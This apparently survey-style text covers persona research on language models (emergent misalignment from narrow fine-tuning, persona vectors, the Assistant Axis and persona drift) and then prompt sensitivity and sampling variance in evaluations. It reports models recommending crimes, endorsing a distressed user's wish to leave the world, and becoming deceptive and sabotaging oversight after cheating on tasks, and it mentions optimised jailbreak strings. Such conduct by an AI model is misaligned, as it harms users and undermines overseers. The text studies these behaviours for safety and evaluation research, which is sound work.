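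Operators can also assign a persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies agents that keep one over a long period. The agents kept the persona robustly while it was in their system-level instructions. After it was removed, the conversation history could either sustain or destabilise the persona, and an agent could return to normal conversation without recovering the assigned identity. This tendency to speak as a particular character was a property of the weights and the harness together.

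An assigned persona may also change a model's decisions less than it seems to. *ANIMASK* (2026) put six models into simulated story worlds and compared their decisions with and without a persona, at 2,824 decision points for each model. One character, Isolde Varne, had a persona that placed her supremacy above any moral restraint. When this called for forceful action, she made a more cautious choice, and the same model made that choice without the persona. Characters could describe their personas accurately in interviews and still decide as the model would without a persona. Much of the apparent obedience to a persona came from cases where the model would have made the same decision without it. At least in these stories, some tendencies stayed with the model when its role changed, which fits poorly with the idea that goals belong wholly to the character.

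### Narrow training with broad effects

If the persona view is right, a model that learns to give a certain kind of reply should also acquire other traits of the sort of character who would give it. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect of this kind, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with code, including statements about harming people or taking over the world.

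Marks and colleagues report that the broad effect disappears when the training prompts include an explicit request for insecure code. The code is essentially the same in both cases, so exposure to it can't fully explain the effect. The updating formula suggests why the request matters, and the table illustrates this with invented numbers for three possible Assistants.

| Character | Probability before training | Chance of adding an unrequested flaw | Probability after one example | Probability after two examples |
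|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 97% | 1% | 45% | 1% |
| Careless | 2% | 20% | 18% | 11% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 37% | 88% |

If the user asks for a flaw, perhaps to teach a class about security, all three characters would supply one about equally often, so the example leaves their probabilities at 97%, 2% and 1%.

If fine-tuning were exact updating between characters, 6,000 examples would make the malicious character practically certain, and models would misbehave far more than researchers observe. Even in a strong case from Turner and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers only 40% of the time. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only updates between characters.

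A sceptic can also object that the persona view would have explained the opposite result just as well. Most programmers who write insecure code are careless or poorly trained, and very few are malicious. If the careless character started at 20% and the malicious one at 0.1%, a single flawed example would raise the malicious one to only 1.6%, so a defender could have cited a harmless model as confirmation. The objection has some force, because predictions made in advance are better evidence for a theory. But malice becomes sixteen times as probable in this example, so the view predicts at least the direction of the change. Marks and colleagues also cite a case where the persona view would have had more trouble explaining the opposite result. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.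 Someone who uses such names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century, and it is hard to think of another link between the two.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested how general the effect is. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers. They gave the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated prompts and counted replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on incorrect answers in any of the eight areas caused misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, a model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

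When a narrow change shifts many behaviours together, a shared cause is the natural explanation. If a model's advice about cars and its willingness to recommend robbery came from unrelated mechanisms, training on the first should not change the second. The shared cause need not be a character. It could be damage to the safeguards that developers add in post-training, but Wang and colleagues found that training on incorrect answers also made a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training broadly misaligned. Confusion does not explain the result either, because the researchers discarded incoherent replies and sampled again.

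The models may instead have picked up a malicious tone from the training answers, which a language model had written on instruction. To examine this, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became misaligned when incorrect answers were rewarded. Because a score carries very little information, they concluded that the model probably already had some representation of bad behaviour that training could strengthen. In some cases the phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the model's written reasoning.

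The evidence supports a few overlapping causes better than a single shared cause that switches a model between good and evil. The models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice. Training on obviously wrong answers led to more absurd or satirical replies than training on subtly wrong ones.

The effect also depends on how much of the training data is bad. With the total fixed at 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, although they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

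Misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on a further 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1%, and similarly brief training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. These experiments show that tendencies are related, so someone who knows about one can guess at others. But because both kinds of training alter the weights, the experiments cannot show that a fixed model's tendencies are stable across situations.

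### Directions inside the network

A shared cause should leave traces inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions in that space that correspond to something a person can name.

A common method is to take the average activations from replies that show a trait and subtract the average from replies that don't:

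$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

If each token had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in flattering replies and (1, 1) in plain ones, the flattery direction $v$ would be the difference, (2, 0). Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of $v$ to its activations while it writes.

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found such directions, which they called persona vectors, for traits including evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, adding one of these vectors causes the corresponding behaviour. System prompts, examples in the context and training data can each shift activations along the same vectors. If a prompt and a round of training both make a model sycophantic through the same direction, a single description covers two very different ways of changing its behaviour.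 The vector for evil could be broken down into more specific components, such as those for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which were active on pre-training text about those subjects.

Wang and colleagues looked for the causes of emergent misalignment without choosing a trait beforehand. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pre-training text. This second network learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a stock of 2.1 million. They compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, tested the 1,000 most promising features by steering with them, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters in the pre-training text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original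 GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

Changes in this feature separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the models still scored 0% on the behavioural test. An evaluator who relied on that test's 44 prompts would have missed a change that later contributed to misbehaviour.

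Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later extended this beyond one company's model in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, which studied four models whose weights are public. Steering single features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones back to nearly normal rates. The researchers also searched a million web documents for likely origins of the features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This fits the claim that pre-training supplies the characters that later training brings out.

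### The Assistant Axis

The work on misalignment concerns bad characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instead studied where the default character lies among all the others, using three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Combining these prompts with 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role. They also collected replies from the models when told to answer as themselves or given no system prompt. Another language model judged how fully each reply expressed its role, and Lu and colleagues discarded the replies that didn't express it at all. They then averaged the activations for each role, separately for full and partial role-play, so one role could have two averages. This gave between 377 and 463 averages, depending on the model.

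They then applied principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, depending on the model. The main direction ran from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. It ordered the roles very similarly in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant lay almost at one end of this direction, 0.03 away on a scale where the most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine directions, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over all fully played roles, and this axis closely matched the main direction.

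Base models appear to have much of this structure already. Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma replies written by the post-trained version, and found nearly identical main directions in the two models. Since both had processed the same text, this result alone shows only that the base model represents the differences between such characters. They also took the axis from post-trained models, used it to steer base versions of Gemma and Llama, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant end, the models described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, more often and people with a religious purpose less often. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely out of helpful human characters and added other traits, such as being an AI.

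Steering the post-trained models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as a debugger and asked for a name, Qwen normally identified itself as Qwen, a language model, but with steering it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years of experience.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to measure how well a model keeps its default character over a conversation. They had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each subject, each with up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to the Assistant in conversations about code and writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever of three AI models played the user. Lu and colleagues call this movement persona drift. In one conversation, Llama answered a distressed user cautiously, later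 claimed a special bond, and then endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

The measurements suggest that "drift" is mostly a response to the user's latest message rather than gradual wear. A statistical model that used only the content of that message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position along the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one. Practical questions could also bring a model back towards the Assistant. In one test, Qwen began by playing a broker who helped with insider trading, moved back towards the Assistant after several ordinary requests for explanations, and then refused half the time when asked about a fake passport. So the position is unstable across situations but fairly predictable from the current one, and a disposition with stated conditions can describe that kind of regularity.

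Distance from the Assistant is a rough guide to behaviour. Lu and colleagues had models play various roles in a first turn and then asked a harmful question. The first turn's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. The demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role, though the two are about equally far from the Assistant. Replies near the Assistant end were very rarely harmful, so the axis is more useful for recognising the default character than for predicting which character will replace it.

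These conversations may not closely resemble real ones, since AI models played the users. Lu and colleagues also left out reasoning models and the largest commercial models, so their results do not show how firmly developers have anchored the Assistant in those models.

### What steering can show about causes

A feature that is active whenever a model writes threats might help cause the threats or might only reflect that the text is threatening. Steering helps distinguish these possibilities because the researcher changes only the activations and keeps the prompt and weights the same, so any systematic difference in behaviour must come from that change.

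Adding a direction to a model's activations can produce a behaviour, but the behaviour may have another cause when nobody intervenes. Experiments that subtract a feature are especially valuable because they test whether the behaviour depends on it. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was more active in misaligned models, and that removing some of that activity reduced the misbehaviour. The direction therefore contributes to the behaviour in those models, though other mechanisms may also contribute.

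Strong steering can also push activations far outside their usual range, where the model may behave in ways it never would in use. Wang and colleagues limited this by allowing at most 10% of replies to be incoherent. Lu and colleagues used a gentler intervention, called activation capping, which acts only when a model moves too far from the Assistant:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

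Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the Assistant Axis, taken to have length one, and $\langle h,v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ along that axis. If the threshold $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same. If the position is 2, the formula adds three units of $v$, raising the position to 5.

They tried this on prompts that ask a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. The unmodified models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time with these prompts, and 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when the question came without a role. Capping cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in the two models tested, Qwen and Llama, without lowering their scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that movement away from the Assistant contributes to the harm, because capping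 keeps activations near values that the models often produce on their own. The remaining 40% or so of harmful responses must have causes that capping doesn't remove.

None of these interventions proves that a direction represents a character. Researchers chose the name "toxic persona" for a feature after reading the text on which it was most active, but "toxic speech" might describe the same text. Wang and colleagues found that steering with this feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce such errors. A character combines many traits, so a feature that controls only some of them may represent something simpler. The case for characters is stronger where steering produces a whole identity, as with Alex Carter's name, job and past.

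### Behaviour that fits no character

Marks and colleagues discuss several kinds of behaviour that seem to count against the view that models play characters. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. It reasoned that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then reversed itself and apologised. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model combined two incompatible ideas about the Assistant, that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic and that it is knowledgeable. They compare the model to an actor with contradictory stage directions.

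This explanation is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since any odd reply could count as a bad performance of a sensible character. An evaluator who wants to predict the next answer would do better with "tends to say no to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic" than with any description of a character. This tendency is narrow and tied to a format, and the persona view gives no reason to expect it beforehand.

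Researchers can also use optimisation to find strings of nearly meaningless text that make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. No ordinary character would become more obliging after reading one. Marks and colleagues think that such a string corrupts the network's portrayal of the Assistant, as getting a novelist drunk might spoil a character. If so, a description of the Assistant predicts behaviour only for inputs that the network processes normally, and claims about the Assistant's tendencies should explicitly exclude these strings.

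Marks and colleagues also worry about the evidence from inside models, because features that survive from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that arise in post-training. Researchers would then find too many familiar human traits and too few unfamiliar mechanisms. Marks and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which fewer than 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model, some of them related to refusing requests. This result eases the worry only if the method finds unfamiliar features as easily as familiar ones. The behavioural results on emergent misalignment avoid this problem because they do not depend on interpreting features.

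### Whether anything acts besides the persona

If the Assistant's traits explained everything an AI assistant does, an evaluator could concentrate on those traits. Marks and colleagues leave open whether they do, and describe a range of views. At one end, the network is like a shoggoth, a tentacled alien from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the network has its own goals, plays the Assistant for its own reasons, and might one day stop. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and every goal belongs to a character in the simulation.

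An intermediate view is that a router, a simple mechanism, chooses which character the model plays. Suppose developers train a model to answer questions but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and to switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, but the system as a whole deceives its users. An evaluator who studied only the characters' honesty would miss this. In the weighted average, the tendency to deceive lies in $P(k \mid c)$, not in any $p_k(c)$.

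In an experiment that bears on these positions, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user offers two tasks and flips a coin to choose between them. One task was a harmless probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and the other was a request for help with mass poisoning. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks and coin assignments, the post-trained model systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

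A pure predictor should not favour one side of a fair coin, so the result counts against the strictest form of the operating-system view, but its explanation is still open. The network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, it may predict stories in which things go well for the Assistant, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into other characters. In each case, the tendency would extend beyond the Assistant's own lines. That agrees with the stories in *ANIMASK*, where a model's default choices limited what an assigned persona could change.

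*Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?* accepts that the friendly mask is not the whole AI, but argues that assuming a single coherent entity behind it is also a mistake. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one participant replied that the shoggoth is just the process that predicts tokens, which anyone can study by looking at the inputs and the resulting scores. That definition is hard to deny, but it no longer implies hidden goals. It also leaves open whether the process has the kind of short description an evaluator needs.

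The essay *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* relied on simulator theory. One reader objected that the theory is not an established consensus and named Beth Barnes and Ryan Greenblatt among those who have written posts criticizing it.

Marks and colleagues accept that goals can arise without a character, since networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from random starting weights and without human examples. They expect language models to reuse characters because the models have already learned them in pre-training, and most post-training teaches models to do things that a helpful person might do. That argument weakens as developers do more post-training, especially if they train models for work that no person in the pre-training text has done. Marks and colleagues did not find the persona view less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but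 this was their impression, not a measurement.

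## Experiments that reword the prompt and repeat the sampling

An evaluator can test a tendency's stability without looking inside the model, whether the tendency belongs to the network or to a character it plays. The evaluator can reword the request and see whether the result changes, or send exactly the same request many times. Researchers have done both on a large scale since 2023, mostly with questions that have right answers, so their results are better evidence about abilities than about tendencies.

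### Early findings on format and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts on 53 tasks that required choosing a label or an option. They varied capitalization, spacing, punctuation and the numbering of options, for example changing "Passage:" to "PASSAGE:". These changes moved the accuracy of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, by up to 76 percentage points. That was an extreme case. The median gap between the best and worst of ten random layouts was 7.5 points.

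Changing the layout could also reverse which model scored higher. When one of the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 led by at least two points with one layout, there was about a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points with a different layout. Layouts that worked well for one model often did not work well for another, so giving every model the same layout did not make a comparison fair.

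In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested how the wording of instructions affects the performance of 20 models. They collected about 5,000 paraphrased instructions for 39 tasks. A language model wrote most of the paraphrases, and people checked them. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the average performance of a small model, Flan-T5-large, by 28% and raised that of a bigger model in the same family by 46%.

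On 15 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases, Mizrahi and colleagues found two paraphrases that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. A task with 175 paraphrases has 15,225 pairs, so the most extreme pair will disagree partly by chance, especially since each paraphrase was tested on only 100 examples. Their measure of overall agreement is more informative. It equals 1 if every paraphrase ranks the models identically and is near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on simple word tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on harder tasks.

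Mizrahi and colleagues recommended testing with many prompts and choosing a summary score that suits the purpose of the test. A developer who wants a model to work however people phrase their requests needs the average score across wordings, while a firm that will write one prompt and keep it needs the best score. The best score is also the relevant one under the orthodox analysis of ability, and the average is closer to a forecast of what users will get.

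### How much of the sensitivity came from scoring

Neither study settled whether the instability came from the models or from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways. One was log-likelihood scoring, the usual method for multiple-choice questions, in which software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and takes the most probable one as its choice. In the other, the model wrote an answer instead, and another language model judged whether it matched the correct one.

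The scoring method made a large difference. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Switching to the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

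Log-likelihood scoring probably fails here because a model trained to chat often begins with a phrase such as "The correct answer is", so the probability that its first token is "B" is a poor guide to the answer it would go on to write. For grammar, comparing probabilities revealed more competence than asking the model for a verdict. Probabilities are therefore informative only if the model might plausibly produce the strings being compared in that context. A language-model judge isn't essential either, since Hua and colleagues got equally consistent rankings on a set of mathematics problems by using careful rules that recognise equivalent expressions.

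Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives an example of the same problem. The study tested models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using five wordings of the prompt. One wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses reached the length limit before giving one. Messing excluded this wording, and the other four produced average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. Prompt wording then accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average score. If Messing had kept the faulty wording and marked the cut-off responses wrong, the share would have been 70%.

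These results cast doubt on part of the earlier evidence, because Sclar and colleagues mostly ranked options by probability and Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on many of their tasks. But Hua and colleagues tested newer models and did not rescore the old outputs, so nobody knows how much of the original 76-point gap came from the scoring method.

Better scoring did not make every ranking stable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation for the four open models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. It reached 0.90 when Hua and colleagues included three commercial models, but a ranking is easier to preserve when some models are much better than others.

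### Steady averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with one model answering every question under all 12 templates. The answers were either all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions, and on 52% of those from GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues present this as evidence of stability, and it is fairly good evidence for any single template. If each template independently had a 2.6% chance of changing the verdict, about 27% of questions would show at least one change among 12. Still, on the 27% of questions with mixed answers, whether the model "knew" the answer depended on which template the evaluator used.

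An average can hide such changes completely. In this invented example, a model answers four questions under two wordings.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong |

The model scores 50% with both wordings, so its average is perfectly steady, although half of its answers changed. Researchers can measure these changes by dividing the variance of the individual results. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $m_i$ be the proportion of wordings under which the model gets question $i$ right. Then

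$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(m_i) + \text{average of } m_i(1-m_i)$$

The first term on the right comes from some questions being harder than others, and the second from the same question getting different results when it is reworded. In the example, $m_i$ is 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the total variance of 0.25 splits into 0.125 for the questions and 0.125 for the wordings. Wording accounts for half of the variance in the answers but does not change the average.

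*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used this division on eight benchmarks. It tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on questions with small changes, such as typos, stray quotation marks, split words or paraphrasing. Changes to the prompt accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds because the study ran each version only once, so it could not distinguish an answer that changed because of a typo from one that would have changed anyway.

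*Brittlebench* mostly tested different changes from those Hua and colleagues tested, so its conclusion that models are brittle doesn't necessarily contradict theirs. Hua and colleagues used clean, well-formed templates. For seven of the eight models in *Brittlebench*, the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on average across the six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most harmful change to individual words, such as a typo, lowered it by between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Typos leave the meaning intact for a human reader, but they change how the tokenizer splits the text, so the model receives less familiar input.

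The findings about rankings also conflict less than they seem to. Romanou and colleagues report that a single kind of change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases. If two neighbours swap places in a ranking of six, the rank correlation is still 0.94, so a ranking can change and still agree closely with the original. But the average correlation was only between 0.63 and 0.67 when the prompt had stray quotation marks or line breaks and no worked examples.

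GPT-5 is an exception, since it lost 5.7 points from paraphrasing. Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning and asked all the models to answer multiple-choice questions with just a letter. The loss might reflect the limited reasoning or trouble with the answer format. Rescoring the same outputs with a judge would help separate these explanations.

In *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should measure changes on each prompt because averages can hide them. They tested 11 models on 16 prompts from each of six datasets, varying tone, sentence form, length and the amount of typing noise. For three commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a measure of change in the answer's exact words averaged between 0.31 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a measure of change in meaning averaged between 0.06 and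 0.12.

Omar and colleagues showed that rewording a question changes the text of the answer a great deal and the content much less. They measured differences between texts, not correctness, so their study doesn't show that right answers became wrong. The human marking by Hua and colleagues is better evidence that results on individual questions change even when the average stays steady.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, broke down the score that a model gives to the right answer into contributions from combinations of words, such as "lay" and "eggs" in a question about which animal does not lay eggs. In 50 open models, rewording the template often reversed or greatly changed these contributions even when the final answer stayed the same. The contributions changed less in larger models, in fine-tuned models and when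 prompts included worked examples. However, any function can be broken down exactly in this way, so an unstable contribution does not prove that the model's own mechanism changed.

### Dividing the variation between item, wording and run

Repeated runs are needed to separate the effect of wording from chance. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle. They ran each of ten prompts 100 times on each model. An automated system rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response.

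For originality, 41% of the variance came from differences between models, 36% from prompts, 12% from prompts suiting some models better than others, and 11% from repeated runs of the same model with the same prompt. For the number of ideas, models accounted for 51% of the variance, repeated runs for 34% and prompts for only 4%. How many ideas a model offers is a tendency more than an ability, and in this experiment it changed little with the prompt but quite a lot between repeated runs.

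The table sets these shares beside those from the other studies.

| Study and quantity | Share from prompts | Other large shares |
|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues, whether an answer is right | About 50% for most open models, over 25% for commercial ones (both include chance) | The rest comes from question difficulty |
| Messing, average MMLU score | 2.7% | Questions 80%, questions that suit some models better 10.5%, models 6.7% |
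| Messing, average rating on a safety test | Under 0.5% | Judges 43.8%, items 20.8%, judges differing by item 16.7% |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 36% | Models 41%, prompts that suit some models better 12%, runs 11% |
| Haase and colleagues, number of ideas | 4% | Models 51%, runs 34% |

Averaging the column for prompts would be a mistake because the shares measure different things. Romanou and colleagues found that prompt changes caused more than half of the variance on MMLU, whereas Messing found 2.7% on the same benchmark. Much of this difference arises because the two studies divided the variance of different quantities. Messing studied the average score over 200 questions, where the changes largely cancel out when a new wording makes some answers right and others wrong. The two studies also used different wordings, and Messing ran each one eight times, which made it possible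 to separate the effect of chance from the effect of wording.

Each share also depends on how much the experiment varied the prompts and the models. Five of the ten prompts in the creativity experiment were deliberate strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas. A model should respond to those, so the 36% partly measures how well it follows instructions. Four of the others made small changes, such as spelling errors or a different order of information. If all the changes had been minor, the share for prompts would probably have been smaller. The share for models would probably also have been smaller if the experiment had used 12 very similar models.

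In the safety test, three language models judged whether responses from four others were safe, and most of the variation came from the judges. The instability may therefore lie outside the model being tested, and a report that a model became less safe might reflect only a change of judge.

### More prompts or more runs

Once evaluators have estimated the variance components, they can work out how many prompts and runs they need. The method comes from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 for tests of people and set out in full in a 1972 book. For a comparison between models that all answer the same questions with the same prompts, the reliability is

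$$G = \frac{V_m}{V_m + \dfrac{V_{mp}}{n_p} + \dfrac{V_e}{n_p n_r}}$$

Here $V_m$ is the variance between models, $V_{mp}$ is the variance from prompts suiting some models better than others, and $V_e$ is the residual variance, which includes chance. There are $n_p$ prompts and $n_r$ runs of each. $G$ is close to 1 when the differences in scores mostly reflect lasting differences between models, and close to 0 when they mostly reflect the choice of prompts and chance.

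Suppose that $V_m$ is 4, $V_{mp}$ is 4 and $V_e$ is 8.

| Design | Calculation | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | 4 / (4 + 4 + 8) | 0.25 |
| One prompt, ten runs | 4 / (4 + 4 + 0.8) | 0.45 |
| Ten prompts, one run each | 4 / (4 + 0.4 + 0.8) | 0.77 |

The last two designs use the same number of runs. Repeating one prompt reduces only the residual, so no number of runs could raise $G$ above 0.5. Adding prompts reduces both sources of error. With the shares that Haase and colleagues found for originality, the three designs would give $G$ values of about 0.64, 0.76 and 0.95.

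A prompt that lowers every model's score by the same amount does not affect $G$, because it leaves the differences between models unchanged. It does affect a claim about one model's score, such as "this model gets 84% right", so the error for such a claim should include the general effect of prompts. The formula also leaves out the choice of questions, which was by far the largest source of variation in Messing's MMLU results.

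Messing used MMLU to test the practical advice to add more questions first and then more wordings. With the same number of model calls, asking each question three times with one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following that advice.

Collecting more data with a single wording can even make the conclusions worse. In another experiment, Messing used language models to judge which of two chatbots had given the better answer, and calculated a 95% confidence interval from one judge and one wording. With 2,000 matches, the interval contained the average result across all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. More matches narrowed the interval around a figure specific to that judge and wording.

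### Random outputs and stable probabilities

A model's probability of giving each output can be stable even when repeated runs account for a large share of the variation in results. A fair die likewise gives different results from throw to throw, though its probability of landing on six stays the same.

An evaluator can test whether a model has a constant rate of some behavior by repeating the sampling. If a model flatters the user in 30% of its replies to a certain message, batches of 100 replies should contain about 30 flattering ones, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Counts of 27, 33 and 30 on three days would fit a constant rate, but counts of 10, 50 and 30 would not, and the evaluator should look for something that had changed, such as the provider's system prompt or the model itself.

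Rare behaviour is harder to measure. If a model never makes a threat in 100 independent runs, its rate of threats could still be above zero. A behaviour with probability $p$ fails to appear in $n$ independent runs with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% for 100 runs gives

$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.03$$

If the true rate were above 3%, the chance of seeing no threats would be less than 5%, so the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. After $n$ runs without a threat, the bound is roughly $3/n$. A service that sends a million replies a day could send almost 30,000 threats a day and still be consistent with this test. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a threat.

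The bound also depends on the runs being independent and representative. One hundred runs of one prompt give no bound for any other prompt. If an evaluator draws ten prompts at random from real use and runs each ten times, and the prompt alone decides whether the model makes a threat, the hundred runs amount to only ten independent observations. The upper bound is then 26%. To estimate how often a behaviour happens in use, it is usually better to run 100 different prompts once each.

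### Why answers differ at temperature zero

Evaluators often set the temperature to zero to remove chance. Thinking Machines showed that setting it to zero does not guarantee identical texts, because server load changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on test scores by running four open models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests processed together).

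One reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across the 12 combinations, or about three of the competition's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about one point. These runs used a common 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. With a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven, the variation almost disappeared.

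Yuan and colleagues give an example of how a tiny difference between runs can change the rest of an answer. At one point, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so the software picked "know". In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software picked "have", and the rest of the answer followed from that word instead. Reasoning models are especially prone to this because they write long answers with many points where two words are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) likewise reports that rounding hardly matters for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters considerably for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

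Engineers can remove this variation by fixing the seed of the random number generator and making the server do its arithmetic in the same way whatever other requests it is handling. Fixing the seed alone is not enough because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the seed controls only the sampling. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that systems for running models have begun to adopt software that keeps the arithmetic the same, though *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that this has a drawback.

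Perfectly repeatable output can mislead an evaluator about stability. If a model assigns a probability of 51% to the right answer and 49% to a wrong one, a repeatable system at temperature zero will be right every time. A hundred such runs give the evaluator no more information than one, and don't show that the two answers were almost equally likely.

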